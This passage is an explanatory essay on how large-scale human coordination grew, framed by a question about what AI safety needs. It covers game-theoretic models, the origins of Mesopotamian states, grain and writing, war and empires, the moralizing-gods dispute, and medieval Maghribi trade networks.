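# How Large-Scale Human Coordination Has Grown: Historical Cases and Lessons for AI Governance

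## What coordination means and how its growth can be measured

Coordination means that separate actors choose their actions jointly, so that all of them do better than if each had chosen alone. The actors may be people, villages, companies or governments. Over the past six thousand years people have come to coordinate in larger groups, over longer distances and on harder problems, with the help of states, merchant networks, joint-stock companies, technical standards and treaties.

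In 2019 the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how people had achieved such advances and where effort would help most today. He asked because many researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, had stopped aiming for a complete technical solution and were working on partial ones. Some of these would only give the world more time to coordinate, and others would help only in a world that already coordinated better than the present one. Wei Dai later added that governance researchers and technical researchers seemed to have different tasks in mind. The governance researchers whose drafts he had read assumed that developers could build safe and competitive AI at a reasonable cost, so the task was to stop them from neglecting safety to get ahead. Technical researchers increasingly suspected that no feasible spending would achieve this. In that case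 the world would have to agree to slow, limit or stop development, and that would take far more coordination.

He asked why human coordination ability seems to lie within a factor of ten of what AI safety needs, rather than far above or below it. One possible answer is selection, since a species that coordinated much worse might not have survived its earlier crises or built advanced AI. He also asked whether some safety work could make agreement harder, by making the danger look smaller or the gains from acting alone look larger. He wondered whether there is a better way to study the subject than reading a great deal of history, and why information technology had changed commerce so much more than diplomacy.

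### Three kinds of problem

The forum LessWrong's *Coordination / Cooperation* page separates coordination, in which actors need to choose jointly, from cooperation, in which they must also resist a short-term gain at the others' expense. Here, "coordination" covers both, since most historical institutions faced both problems at once. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, can distinguish the two. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

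In a matching problem, everyone gains from making the same choice and nobody gains by choosing differently. The standard example is which side of the road to drive on.

| | B drives left | B drives right |
|---|---|---|
| **A drives left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A drives right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Once drivers have settled on a side of the road, the rule needs little policing, because a driver who breaks it endangers himself. The hard part is settling on a side, or moving everybody from an old choice to a better one.

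In an assurance problem, each actor will cooperate only if confident enough that the others will. Philosophers often call it the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. The entry *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these typical payoffs.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
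| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will hunt stag. Hunting stag then yields 4*p* on average and hunting hare yields 3 for certain, so A cooperates only if *p* is at least 3/4. Now suppose somebody insures the hunters, so that a stag hunter whose partner deserts him receives 2 instead of 0. Hunting stag now yields 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average, which reaches 3 when *p* is 1/2. The insurance lowers the threshold by reducing A's loss if B deserts him. It doesn't make success more valuable, and no payout is needed if both hunters turn up.

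Assurance is harder with more parties. If success requires eleven parties instead of two, and each decides independently, A needs a 3/4 chance that all ten others will cooperate, so each of them must be about 97% likely to do so.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each actor does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. The payoffs below come from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1984 book on cooperation, and later models such as *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) use them too.

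| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, if B cooperates, A might get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that ordinary exchange has this structure, since each trader would most like to receive the other's goods and keep his own. Confidence in the other party is enough to bring about cooperation in a stag hunt, but it doesn't help here, because a trader who is certain that his partner will deliver has more to gain by cheating than one who is unsure.

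### What repetition changes

Traders who expect to meet again can punish cheating. The simplest threat is permanent retaliation, in which a trader cooperates until the other side defects and then defects forever. Whether this works depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a trader puts on the next round's payoff compared with this round's. δ can also represent the probability that there will be a next round.

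Cooperating forever yields 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Cheating now yields 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating yields at least as much as cheating when δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. The numerator is the gain from cheating once, and the denominator is the gap between the cheat's payoff and the payoff under permanent retaliation.

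The calculation assumes that the other side notices cheating at once. If cheating stays hidden for two rounds, the cheat collects 5 twice, and δ must be at least 0.71. This is one reason why verification, the means by which parties check that the others are keeping an agreement, matters so much in arms control. The players must also not know which round will be the last. If both know that it is the tenth, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. The threat of defection in the tenth round therefore cannot deter defection in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people do not always follow this reasoning. When Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play a hundred rounds in 1950, the players did not defect in every round.

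Even when a game has no known end, cooperation depends partly on trust. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a formula for a player who is unsure whether the other will follow the cooperative strategy or always defect. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player who is certain of the other's cooperation needs a δ of at least 0.5 to cooperate. The threshold rises to 0.6 if the player thinks the two strategies are equally likely, and to about 0.85 if the chance of cooperation is only one in ten. In laboratory experiments, Andres varied whether players could talk first and the payoff to a player who cooperates while the other defects. Talking increased cooperation, but so did raising that payoff, even when players could talk, which suggests that talking did not remove all doubt about what the other player would do.

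Repetition therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into something close to an assurance problem. *Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals* (2013) describes the result as a coordination game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. For δ = 3/4, two players who use permanent retaliation average 3 each per round, and two who always defect average 1 each. When a retaliator meets a constant defector, the retaliator averages 0.75 and the defector averages 2, so cooperation is now the best reply to a retaliator.

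Demski (2020) argues in *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* that the hard part of cooperation is agreeing which arrangement to enforce. Repeated games usually have many stable outcomes (the folk theorem), and these favour different players. Suppose that A cooperates only two-thirds of the time and threatens permanent defection unless B always cooperates. On Axelrod's payoffs, A averages 3⅔ and B averages 2. B resents the bargain, but it still gives him more than the 1 he would get from permanent conflict. If two sides insist on incompatible arrangements, they can end up with mutual defection. A reader who tried Demski's claim on five textbook cases thought that it fitted climate negotiations and the nuclear arms race well, but fitted advertising badly because the law limits what rival firms may say to each other.

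### Expectations and promises

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can match their choices without talking. In one of his games, recounted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, two partners each name "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they name the same one. Players do well by looking for a focal point, an option that stands out to both and that each expects the other to notice. A couple who lose each other in a department store can likewise reunite by going to an obvious place. The philosopher David Lewis built on this in *Convention* (1969), arguing that a convention holds because everyone expects everyone else to follow it, and that these expectations rest on common knowledge.

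A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The entry *Common Knowledge* (2001) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of students who have each heard privately that their teacher will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. Once one student says it aloud, they can act on it together.

The political scientist Michael Chwe has applied the idea to politics and ritual. In *Elevating Common Knowledge*, Chwe (2015) imagines millions of people who would each join a march if a million others did, but nobody marches because nobody expects the others to. Private leaflets do little to change that, whereas people who hear a public announcement can know that the others have heard it too. Chwe also describes a study by Eric Arias in a village in Oaxaca, Mexico. A radio drama against domestic violence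 had no significant effect on the attitudes of people who heard it alone at home, but it did have an effect when it was played over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting. This is good evidence that hearing a message in public matters, though it comes from one village, and neighbours who listen together can also discuss what they hear.

Common knowledge is not enough where people can enjoy a benefit without paying for it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson studied public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped to provide them. Suppose each contribution of $1 produces benefits worth $10, which the whole group shares equally. A contributor in a group of five gets back $2, so he gains by paying, but in a group of a hundred he gets back only 10 cents and would rather let the others pay. Olson concluded that large groups usually need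 compulsion, or some private reward for those who contribute.

Promises face a similar problem. In 1740 David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each needs the other's help, but the farmer whose corn ripens first has nothing to gain by helping once his own crop is in. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, so both lose part of their harvest. The farmers lack a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because the promiser would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. On Axelrod's payoffs, the farmer who moves second gains 2 by breaking his promise, so he could make it believable by putting down a deposit of more than 2 that he forfeits if he doesn't help. Schelling concluded more generally that a party can gain by giving up some of its own freedom to act.

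### Measuring coordination capacity

Coordination capacity is how many actors can coordinate, how hard a problem they can coordinate on, and how quickly they can do it. The number of actors is the easiest of these to measure. A problem is harder when actors are more tempted to defect, when cooperators lose more if others defect, and when cheating takes longer to detect. Speed is the time between recognising a problem and having a working arrangement.

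No single number combines the three. Tens of millions of drivers who keep to one side of the road solve an easy problem at a large scale, while two rival powers that limit their weapons solve a hard problem at the smallest possible scale. Wei Dai's factor of ten has no obvious unit for the same reason. Counting agreements can also mislead, because a government that promises to do what it had already planned adds no capacity to coordinate. The useful comparison is between what the parties did and what they would have done on their own. The latter is often uncertain, which is partly why researchers disagree about how well humanity has coordinated on dangerous technology.

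### Five candidate causes

Easier record-keeping and access to information could have raised coordination capacity by letting people see what others had promised and done. In the games above, this exposes cheating sooner and, when the records are public, helps create common knowledge.

Another candidate is enforcement through repeated dealing. People who expect to trade for years have more to lose by cheating than strangers who meet once. If they also tell others about cheats, a trader who commits a single fraud can lose the business of a whole community.

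Coercion changes the payoffs directly. A ruler who fines anyone who defects more than 2 points removes the temptation to defect in Axelrod's game. Rivalry works more slowly, by spreading the practices of groups that win. Assadi interprets the spread of farming this way in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

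Shared scientific understanding may matter because people cannot agree to pursue a gain that some of them do not believe in. If one hunter thinks his share of the stag is worth less than 3, he will not join the hunt, however much he trusts the others.

Finally, a crisis can make the status quo worse. If hares become scarce and hunting alone yields 2 instead of 3, a hunter needs only a 1/2 chance that his partner will turn up. A crisis can also draw everyone's attention to the same problem at once. But it may also shorten people's time horizons, which would lower δ and weaken cooperation that depends on future dealings.

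### Why causes are hard to establish

These causes often arrived together. A war may bring a crisis, a stronger ruler and better tax records within a few years, making it hard to tell which of them mattered.

Failed attempts also leave fewer records than successful ones, which can make a common practice look like a cause of success. If a hundred merchant associations kept written accounts and collapsed, account-keeping explains little about why ten others that also kept accounts survived for centuries.

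An institution's usefulness does not explain its origin either. Farming eventually supported cities and states, but nobody took it up for that purpose, and Assadi notes that early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers. He argues that farming spread because it helped communities in conflict, so the welfare of farmers does not explain its spread. The people who created courts, companies and treaties also often wanted something narrower than the benefits later generations got from them.

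Coordination may also benefit one group and harm another. Firms that agree to raise prices are coordinating well, but they harm their customers. Peasants who pay tribute to avoid a massacre do better than if they refused, but only because the ruler has threatened them. Growth in the capacity to coordinate therefore does not prove that welfare has grown, and each case needs an account of who gained and who lost.

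The best way to identify causes is to find a natural experiment, a historical event that changed conditions in some places and not others, almost at random. Researchers can then estimate the event's effects by comparing the two groups of places. Such events are rare, but where none exists, dates can still rule out some explanations. For example, if a state introduced a tax a century after its main conquests, that tax cannot have paid for them.

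## Early states, writing and religion, 4000 BCE to 500 CE

The earliest known states arose in Mesopotamia, the region around the Tigris and Euphrates rivers, mostly in modern Iraq. From about 6000 BCE, people in the south lived in lineages, large kin groups that claimed a common ancestor. Each lineage settled its own quarrels and organised its own shared work. By 2700 BCE, several cities ruled the surrounding countryside, received tribute from it and kept written accounts.

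Scholars explain the change in two ways. The cooperative theory, which goes back to Hobbes and Locke, holds that people accepted a government because it gave them something they could not organise for themselves, such as peace or a shared canal. The extractive theory, which Marx and Engels made famous, holds that a powerful group founded the state to take other people's produce, and that public goods came later, when the ruled could bargain for them. Mancur Olson, whose work on public goods supports the cooperative theory, also wrote a well-known version of the extractive one, in which roving bandits settle wherever taking people's produce is most profitable.

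### The river shift of 2850 BCE

Early states grew up on productive farmland, which is consistent with both theories. But *The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2022) studies an event for which the two theories make different predictions.

Southern Iraq gets too little rain for crops. Much of it was marsh until about 3500 BCE, when the region began to dry out, and by about 3000 BCE nobody could farm there without river water. Families beside a river could irrigate from it. But silt had raised the riverbed above the plain, and only natural banks held the water in. After heavy rain in Turkey and Syria, the Tigris could double its flow in two days. A flood that broke the bank could send a river into a new bed within weeks, typically 30 to 40 km away. A river changed course this way around 2850 BCE, and farmers below the break lost their water, while the river above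 it stayed in place.

The cooperative theory predicts new states along the abandoned riverbed, because farmers there now needed long canals that served several communities, and no community could count on the others to do their share of the work. The extractive theory predicts that states were more likely to form where the river still ran, since dry fields yield nothing for a ruler to tax.

Allen and colleagues divided the plain into 1,374 squares, each 5 km by 5 km, and recorded what archaeologists had found in each for five periods between 3900 and 2700 BCE. They counted a square as having lost its river if its centre was within 5 km of a river in one period but not in the next. They counted it as part of a state if it was in the territory of a city with a palace, a temple or a ziggurat (the raised platform at the centre of a government district).

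States were spreading across the plain anyway, so Allen and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which removes the general trend by comparing the change in these squares after the river shifted with the change in other squares over the same period. In an invented example, the share of squares under a state rises from 5% to 30% where the river left and from 5% to 17% elsewhere. The first gain is 25 points and the second is 12, so losing the river accounts for the remaining 13.

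The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally if the river had stayed. Nobody can observe that, but the two groups had changed in similar ways in the earlier periods. Squares with more settlements, a city or a canal were also no more or less likely to lose their river, so it is unlikely that people had diverted the water themselves.

The actual estimate is also 13 percentage points, which is large because only 6% of squares belonged to a state on average over the five periods. The whole effect comes from new states rather than older ones such as Uruk. Squares that lost the river also became 12 points more likely to have a canal, a rise of about 40%. The chance that the nearest city had a defensive wall rose by 10 points, compared with an average of about 14%. The chance that the nearest city left clay tablets, most of which record the collection or redistribution of tribute,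 rose by 22 points, compared with an average of 19%.

These governments did little of the work themselves. Each was led by a *lugal*, literally "big man", whom later translators call a king. He headed the leading lineage but could not enforce his authority over members of the others. He made decisions with the other lineage heads, probably with an assembly as well, and the heads got their own people to dig the canals and deliver the tribute. This reduced a problem among thousands of farmers to one among a few leaders who could expect to deal with each other for years. Allen and colleagues searched 5,885 tablets for Sumerian words and found that *lugal*, in any of its forms, and the words for canals and tribute appear only after the river shift.

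The findings are strong evidence against the simplest extractive theory, in which rulers go wherever the harvest is richest. They are weaker evidence that farmers consented, partly because tablets that record tribute don't show whether it was given willingly. Losing the river may also have made farmers easier to tax, since whoever controls a long canal can cut off a farmer's water. Karl Wittfogel similarly argued that complex irrigation needs a state, which then becomes repressive.

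The sample is also smaller than the number of squares suggests, because the main result rests on five new states: Abu Salabikh, Nippur, Adab, Umma and Larsa. Scholars disagree about when some of them began. *Writing and the State*, by Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan, describes Nippur as a small state by 3100 BCE and Umma and Larsa as city-states by 2900 BCE, which would place all three before the river moved. Uruk was older still, with public buildings by about 3900 BCE. The river shift therefore better explains why government spread to new places than how it first arose.

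### Why states stayed rare

People in most places could have gained from working together on shared projects, but many of those places did not form states. Allen and colleagues argue that this is because farmers usually had an easier choice. They could move to the new river or take up herding. These options are like the hare in the stag hunt, which each hunter can catch alone.

States formed only where the benefits of staying and cooperating were unusually large. When the river shifted away, the chance of statehood rose by 18 percentage points in densely settled areas but barely changed in thinly settled ones. Because of the way the plain slopes, villages in a north–south line could share one canal, while villages in an east–west line each needed their own. The river shift led to states only where villages lay north–south and had to agree on how to use the same water. The effect was also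 larger where irrigation could increase harvests more, and along the slow, shallow Euphrates, which is easier to draw water from than the Tigris.

A wider comparison also suggests that state formation depended partly on what other land people could move to. *The Origins of States* describes work by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who compared each place's farming potential with that of the surrounding land. States were much more likely to form in places like the Nile valley, where fertile land borders poor land, than on the plains of the American Midwest, where land quality varies little from one district to the next. This pattern fits both theories, because people with nowhere better to go have more reason to cooperate with their neighbours and less chance of escaping a tax collector.

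### Grain and taxation

Some versions of the extractive theory emphasize crops instead of rivers. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2019), in a draft of *The Origin of the State*, argue that states arose from grain farming because rulers could take the grain. The political scientist James Scott explains why grain was easy to take. Wheat and barley grow above ground in fixed fields, ripen at a predictable time and keep well in a granary, so a tax collector knows when to come and what to look for. A farmer can leave root crops in the ground until he needs them, and they rot soon after he digs them up.

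*State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation and writing* (Opie and Atkinson, 2025) tested this on 868 cultures. Related cultures often inherit their crops and institutions together, so counting each culture as separate evidence would exaggerate any link between the two. Opie and Atkinson therefore placed the cultures on a family tree of the world's languages. They then used a statistical model to estimate, from the traits of known cultures, how often their ancestors gained or lost one trait, such as statehood, depending on whether they already had another, such as grain. The estimates suggest which trait tended to come first.

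Opie and Atkinson defined a state as a society with at least three levels of authority above the local community. Grain was the main crop in 84% of the states and 52% of the other societies. In their model, cultures with grain became states at a rate of 0.07, and cultures without it at a rate of zero. Fourteen states relied mainly on other crops, and most of these were small and in tropical Africa. Among the 241 societies of the Atlantic–Congo language family, they found no link between grain and statehood.

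Intensive farming, which uses methods such as irrigation and fertiliser to keep land in use, seems to have resulted from states more than it caused them. Cultures that practised it became states at twice the rate of those that did not, but states adopted it at six times the rate of other societies.

The model also suggests that taxation arose only in societies that relied on grain, and writing only in societies that levied taxes. These two results are less certain, because Opie and Atkinson had tax data for only 83 societies. The evidence linking grain to taxation also became weak when they allowed for the possibility that the ancestors of the largest language families already grew grain.

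A critique, *Bayesian phylogenetic analyses cannot be used to test hypotheses about the evolution*, argues that this method cannot identify what caused states to form, and that Opie and Atkinson's conclusions are therefore unwarranted. There is good reason for this concern, because cultures inherit some institutions from their ancestors but also copy neighbours and submit to conquerors, who may bring grain, tax collectors and scribes all at once. Opie and Atkinson acknowledge that their model does not represent borrowing explicitly. They repeated the analysis assuming that the traits had appeared late in each large language family, and the estimated order of events stayed the same.

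That check does not correct for how recent the data are. Benati and colleagues point out that most observations in the smaller sample, which supplied the figures on taxes and writing, date from 1800 to 1950 CE. The model uses them to reconstruct changes that began more than five thousand years earlier.

Grain also cannot explain why new states formed in Iraq where the river shifted away but not where it stayed, because barley was the staple crop across the plain. The two findings are compatible if grain made taxation practical over a wide region and the need for canals helped determine where in that region governments formed.

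### Size first, then writing

A government that collects grain from thousands of households has to know which ones have handed over their share. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, asked when in a society's growth such knowledge begins to matter. They studied 285 polities, or politically independent societies, in 30 regions, drawn from Seshat, a database in which researchers code historical societies century by century. Nine measures described each polity. Some covered size, such as population, territory and the population of the capital, and others covered writing, texts, money and government.

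Shin and colleagues combined the nine measures by principal component analysis, which replaces many related measures with a few summary scores. The first score accounts for 77% of the variation and rises with all nine measures, so it works as a rough index of overall development. The second accounts for 6% of the variation. It rises with writing, money and texts but falls with territory and population, so polities that handle information well for their size score high on it.

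They then averaged the second scores of polities with similar first scores. As development rose, this average fell, then rose, then fell again. It would have stayed level if size and information had grown in step. Polities at first grew mainly in size, then their writing, texts and money developed faster, and after that size again grew faster.

The first turning point, the Scale Threshold, is at about −2.5 on the first score. At this size, information systems begin to catch up. Upper Egypt was near this threshold around 3600 BCE and the Paris Basin around 400 BCE. The second turning point, the Information Threshold, is at about −0.5. Beyond it, growth in size is again the main change. Susiana, in south-western Iran, was near the second threshold around 3000 BCE. Japan's Kansai region crossed it between 400 and 500 CE, and within another century the region had a national treasury and a law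 code.

Shin and colleagues suggest that poor information limits how large a society can grow. A chief can remember what a few dozen families owe him, but not what a few thousand do, and he cannot tell whether a distant official is cheating. Written records and money ease these problems. Shin and colleagues also suggest that some societies that collapsed without an obvious outside cause had outgrown their means of handling information, though they had too little data to test this.

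The Americas do not fit the pattern well. Of the six American regions in the sample, only Cuzco, under the Inca, crossed the Information Threshold, and its information score was very low. The Inca kept records on knotted cords called *quipu* and had no writing. Shin and colleagues think that most American societies in the sample never grew large enough to need writing, partly because they had no animals that could carry people or heavy loads. But the sample leaves out the Maya, Teotihuacan and the Aztecs.

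The order of events is clearer than the cause. Shin and colleagues found the thresholds by inspecting an averaged curve, and polities between the two thresholds varied widely. Societies also became more alike beyond the second threshold, but perhaps only because they had reached the top of Seshat's scales, which were designed for premodern societies.

### Accounts and temples in Mesopotamia

People in Mesopotamia invented writing for bookkeeping. Administrators had long counted goods with clay tokens. Later they sealed the tokens inside clay balls and marked the surface with the tokens' impressions to show what was inside. Then they stopped using tokens and made the marks on flat clay tablets. Around 3300 BCE, scribes at Uruk developed true writing. They could then list people and resources and combine many transactions in one document, which let officials check deliveries they had not seen.

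Benati and colleagues followed 32 polities at fifty-year intervals from about 3450 to 2900 BCE and compared each before and after it adopted writing. After adoption, polities had more and larger government buildings. They also left more pictures of officials at work and of priest-kings, which Benati and colleagues treat as signs of a bureaucracy with several levels. Writing had no clear effect on fortifications or metal weapons, which were associated instead with the earlier numerical tablets.

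Rulers chose whether to adopt writing, which makes its effects hard to isolate. Uruk was by far the largest city when its scribes invented writing, which agrees with Shin and colleagues' finding that size comes first. But neither a city's size nor its distance from Uruk explains which cities adopted writing later. It spread to polities under religious elites. When Benati and colleagues accounted for this and other influences on adoption, most of the apparent effects of writing disappeared, and only the link with pictures of officials at work remained.

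They think southern temples needed writing because they employed many unrelated people and needed a formal way to track what each owed. Northern rulers relied on relatives, who had personal obligations to them. In their view, temples led to writing, which then strengthened the state. But the figures would look the same if temples were simply good at both keeping accounts and putting up large buildings, and with 32 polities it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

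Either way, writing was not necessary for a state. The Asante of West Africa and the Inca both ran large ones without it.

### War and the growth of empires

Record-keeping can explain how rulers managed large territories, but not why they wanted them. The most disputed explanation is war. Supporters of this explanation argue that larger and better organised societies defeated badly organised ones, so over many centuries the societies that could get large numbers of people to act together survived. The threat of defeat also gave people a reason to put up with taxes and commanders.

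Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, tested this against its rivals with a larger version of Seshat, which covers 373 societies in 35 regions. They chose 17 possible causes, including irrigation, trade, money, cereal crops, class divisions, religion, farming yields and military technology. They tested all 131,072 possible combinations of these causes to see how well each predicted a society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchy and how specialised its government would be a century later. Each prediction also took account of the society's present state, since large societies tend to stay large.

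The best models combined farming with war. The arrival of iron and cavalry was the strongest predictor of all three features, and the range of weapons and armour in use also helped predict them. Higher yields and a longer history of agriculture predicted growth, but trade, irrigation and other public works did not. The best models based on farming and useful public functions scored between 23 and 63 points worse on a standard measure of fit. A model that scores 10 points worse than the best one has essentially no support.

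For size, the best model is roughly:

next century's size = −0.24 + 1.2 × size − 0.04 × size² + 0.10 × farming yield + 0.00002 × years since farming began + 0.16 × iron and cavalry

Size is on a logarithmic scale, so each extra unit means a tenfold increase. When iron and cavalry have both arrived, the last variable rises from 0 to 2 and adds 0.32, which roughly doubles a polity's size within a century. Growth then continues but slows, because the negative term matters more as size increases. In each major part of Eurasia, empires of around three million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry.

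Cavalry is a good test of whether military technology helped create large states or resulted from them. Stateless herders on the steppe north of the Black Sea invented mounted warfare, so large states cannot have been its source. Turchin and colleagues also cite Hawaii, where several chiefdoms ruled the islands when Captain Cook arrived in 1778. Soon after Western weapons became available, one ruler used them to unite the archipelago.

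In the news story *Does warfare make societies more complex?*, Turchin said that "the majority of archaeologists are against the warfare theory" and attributed this to a dislike of the idea that anything good could come of war. There are other reasons to doubt the theory. Iron improved farm tools as well as swords, as Turchin and colleagues acknowledge, and horses carry messages and officials as well as soldiers. Turchin and colleagues also explain the size of the Inca empire partly by the llama, which could carry supplies but not warriors. Military technology reached places on the main routes across Eurasia and Africa sooner, and other useful ideas could have spread along the same routes. Some of the effect the model attributes to war may therefore come from transport, farming or contact with other societies.

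Iron and cavalry spread from about 1000 BCE, some two thousand years after the first states in Iraq, so they can explain large empires but not the origin of government. This distinction also removes most of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Allen and colleagues studied where governments first appeared within one plain, while Turchin and colleagues studied which societies around the world became larger and more complex over the following century. Canals could matter a great deal for where governments first appeared and very little for which societies grew larger and more complex.

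Turchin and colleagues also measured size and organisation, not welfare, so their results do not show whether these empires benefited the people in them.

Much of this evidence depends on the Seshat database. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, lists eight quantitative works on the growth of social complexity, six of which draw on Seshat. An error in the database could therefore appear in several studies that seem to confirm each other. Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History*, finds that academic historians have largely avoided such methods. A dispute about religion gave them some reason to avoid them.

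### The dispute over moralizing gods

In a village, neighbours usually notice cheating, but strangers in a city can often get away with it. According to the Big Gods theory, belief in all-knowing gods who punish wrongdoing could have allowed societies to grow, because it gave people a reason to behave well even when nobody was watching.

If the theory is right, moralizing gods should appear before societies become large. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues, using the Seshat database, reported in *Nature* that complex societies had come first throughout world history.

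Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2019) soon reanalysed the data in *Corrected analyses show that moralizing gods precede complex societies*, which reversed the order again and warned of serious problems with the data. The main difficulty was how to treat missing evidence. A society without writing leaves no account of what its gods were thought to punish. If researchers treat this as evidence that the belief was absent, moralizing gods will seem to appear at the same time as writing. Since societies usually grow large before they develop writing, as Shin and colleagues found, the gods will then seem to follow growth even if people had believed in them for centuries.

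Whitehouse's team defended the result in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*. They said historical evidence showed that complex societies came before moralizing gods in six of the twelve regions they had analysed. The finding would change in three or more of the other six only if belief in such gods had existed at least five hundred years before anyone wrote it down. Five hundred years is a long time, but nobody knows how long such a belief can go unrecorded in a society that doesn't write.

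*Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)* instead criticises how the Seshat team turned historical evidence into codes and asks how far expert historians had taken part. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the *Nature* paper in 2021.

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) returned to the question in *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions*. They concluded that complex societies and moralizing religions so often occur together because warfare between groups, supported by plentiful resources, had encouraged both, not because either had caused the other. On his blog Turchin called this a decisive rejection of the Big Gods theory. He reported that five of the six published commentaries were broadly positive. In the sixth, *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2022) maintained that the origin of moralizing religious beliefs remained unresolved.

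Purzycki and colleagues have the better case. The new analysis is an improvement because it tests several explanations together instead of asking only which came first. But no statistical method can recover what people believed before anyone wrote it down. The evidence doesn't show that large societies needed moralizing gods, though it is too thin to rule out that such gods made a difference.

Religion could help people coordinate in other ways. In southern Mesopotamia, temples organised labour and food supplies long before there is evidence to show whether their gods cared about honesty. Between 3100 and 2900 BCE, several cities also jointly held religious festivals that moved from place to place. Public ceremonies of this kind can create common knowledge.

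### Councils and kings

Evidence from Mesopotamia suggests that large groups could act together without a powerful ruler, although most accounts of early states feature one. Allen and colleagues describe governments in which the ruler, or *lugal*, depended on other lineage heads to carry out decisions, and in which assemblies probably helped make them.

Elsewhere too, the tools of large-scale government did not always come with one-man rule. Benati and colleagues cite the political scientist David Stasavage's finding that societies with writing were just as likely to govern through councils as those without it. Turchin and colleagues found that a taller hierarchy did not predict further growth in size, though a council can head a tall hierarchy just as a king can. The archaeologist Gary Feinman, whose work Shin and colleagues discuss, accepts that larger populations tend to have more complex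 politics but calls the relationship "messy". He argues that much depends on how a society's institutions connect people.

Shared government did not necessarily last. Historians report that assemblies in Iraq lost their role in decisions from about 2000 BCE and that slavery became more important. But when Allen and colleagues extended their study to five later river shifts, most of them under established states and empires, they again found more canals where the river had moved away. Rulers who no longer needed an assembly's agreement still had reason to keep the fields watered, since they could collect no tribute from dry land. A government that could make several communities keep an agreement about water could also take more from them than they had agreed to give.

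## Medieval merchants and trade without a common state, 1000 to 1500

Between about 1000 and 1500, merchants moved growing quantities of goods around the Mediterranean and across Europe, although no government controlled more than a small part of the routes. Masten and Prufer (2014) say long-distance trade flourished among small, fragmented political units. A merchant in Genoa could sue a neighbour, but a Genoese judge could not seize the goods of a debtor in Cairo.

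Merchants therefore had to trust people who could easily rob them. An agent overseas might lie about the price he received, a stranger at a fair might deliver bad cloth and disappear, and a foreign ruler might confiscate a whole cargo. Economists have used repeated games to explain how the prospect of future business kept such people honest. Some historians reply that courts and princes enforced much of this honesty.

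### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribis were Jewish traders from the western Muslim world (Spain, Sicily and North Africa west of Egypt). By the eleventh century they traded from Iberia to Constantinople. A Maghribi in Fustat, now part of Cairo, could avoid a long journey by having another Maghribi sell his goods in Palermo. But the agent could report a lower price than he received and keep the difference.

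The economist Avner Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) and *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993) that the traders solved this problem by forming a coalition. They hired agents only from their own group and shared news of how each agent had behaved. If an agent cheated one of them, none of the others would hire him.

An invented example shows why this made trade cheaper. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and can steal 20 once, in place of that period's wage. If he stays honest and earns *w* every period, his wages are worth *w*/(1 − 0.9), or 10*w*. If he steals and nobody hires him again, he gets only the 20. He stays honest if 10*w* is at least 20, so a wage of 2 is enough.

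If another merchant will hire him in the next period at the same wage, stealing yields 20 + 9*w*. The 10*w* he earns by staying honest matches that only if the wage is at least 20. That is as much as he could steal, so the merchant gains nothing by paying it to prevent theft. If a dismissed cheat has a chance *h* of finding work in each period, the necessary wage is 2 + 18*h*. A one-in-ten chance raises it from 2 to 3.8, and an even chance raises it to 11.

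In Greif's model, even a merchant who was not the victim has a reason not to hire a known cheat, who needs a higher wage to stay honest. Suppose that every job has an even chance of ending after each period, perhaps because the merchant dies. An agent with a clean record finds another job at once, so he has a lifetime of wages to lose, and a wage of 2 is still enough to keep him honest. A known cheat can expect no other job after this one, so his wages are worth only about 1.8*w* to him, and he needs a wage of 11. Merchants therefore avoid him to save money, and nobody has to punish them for hiring him.

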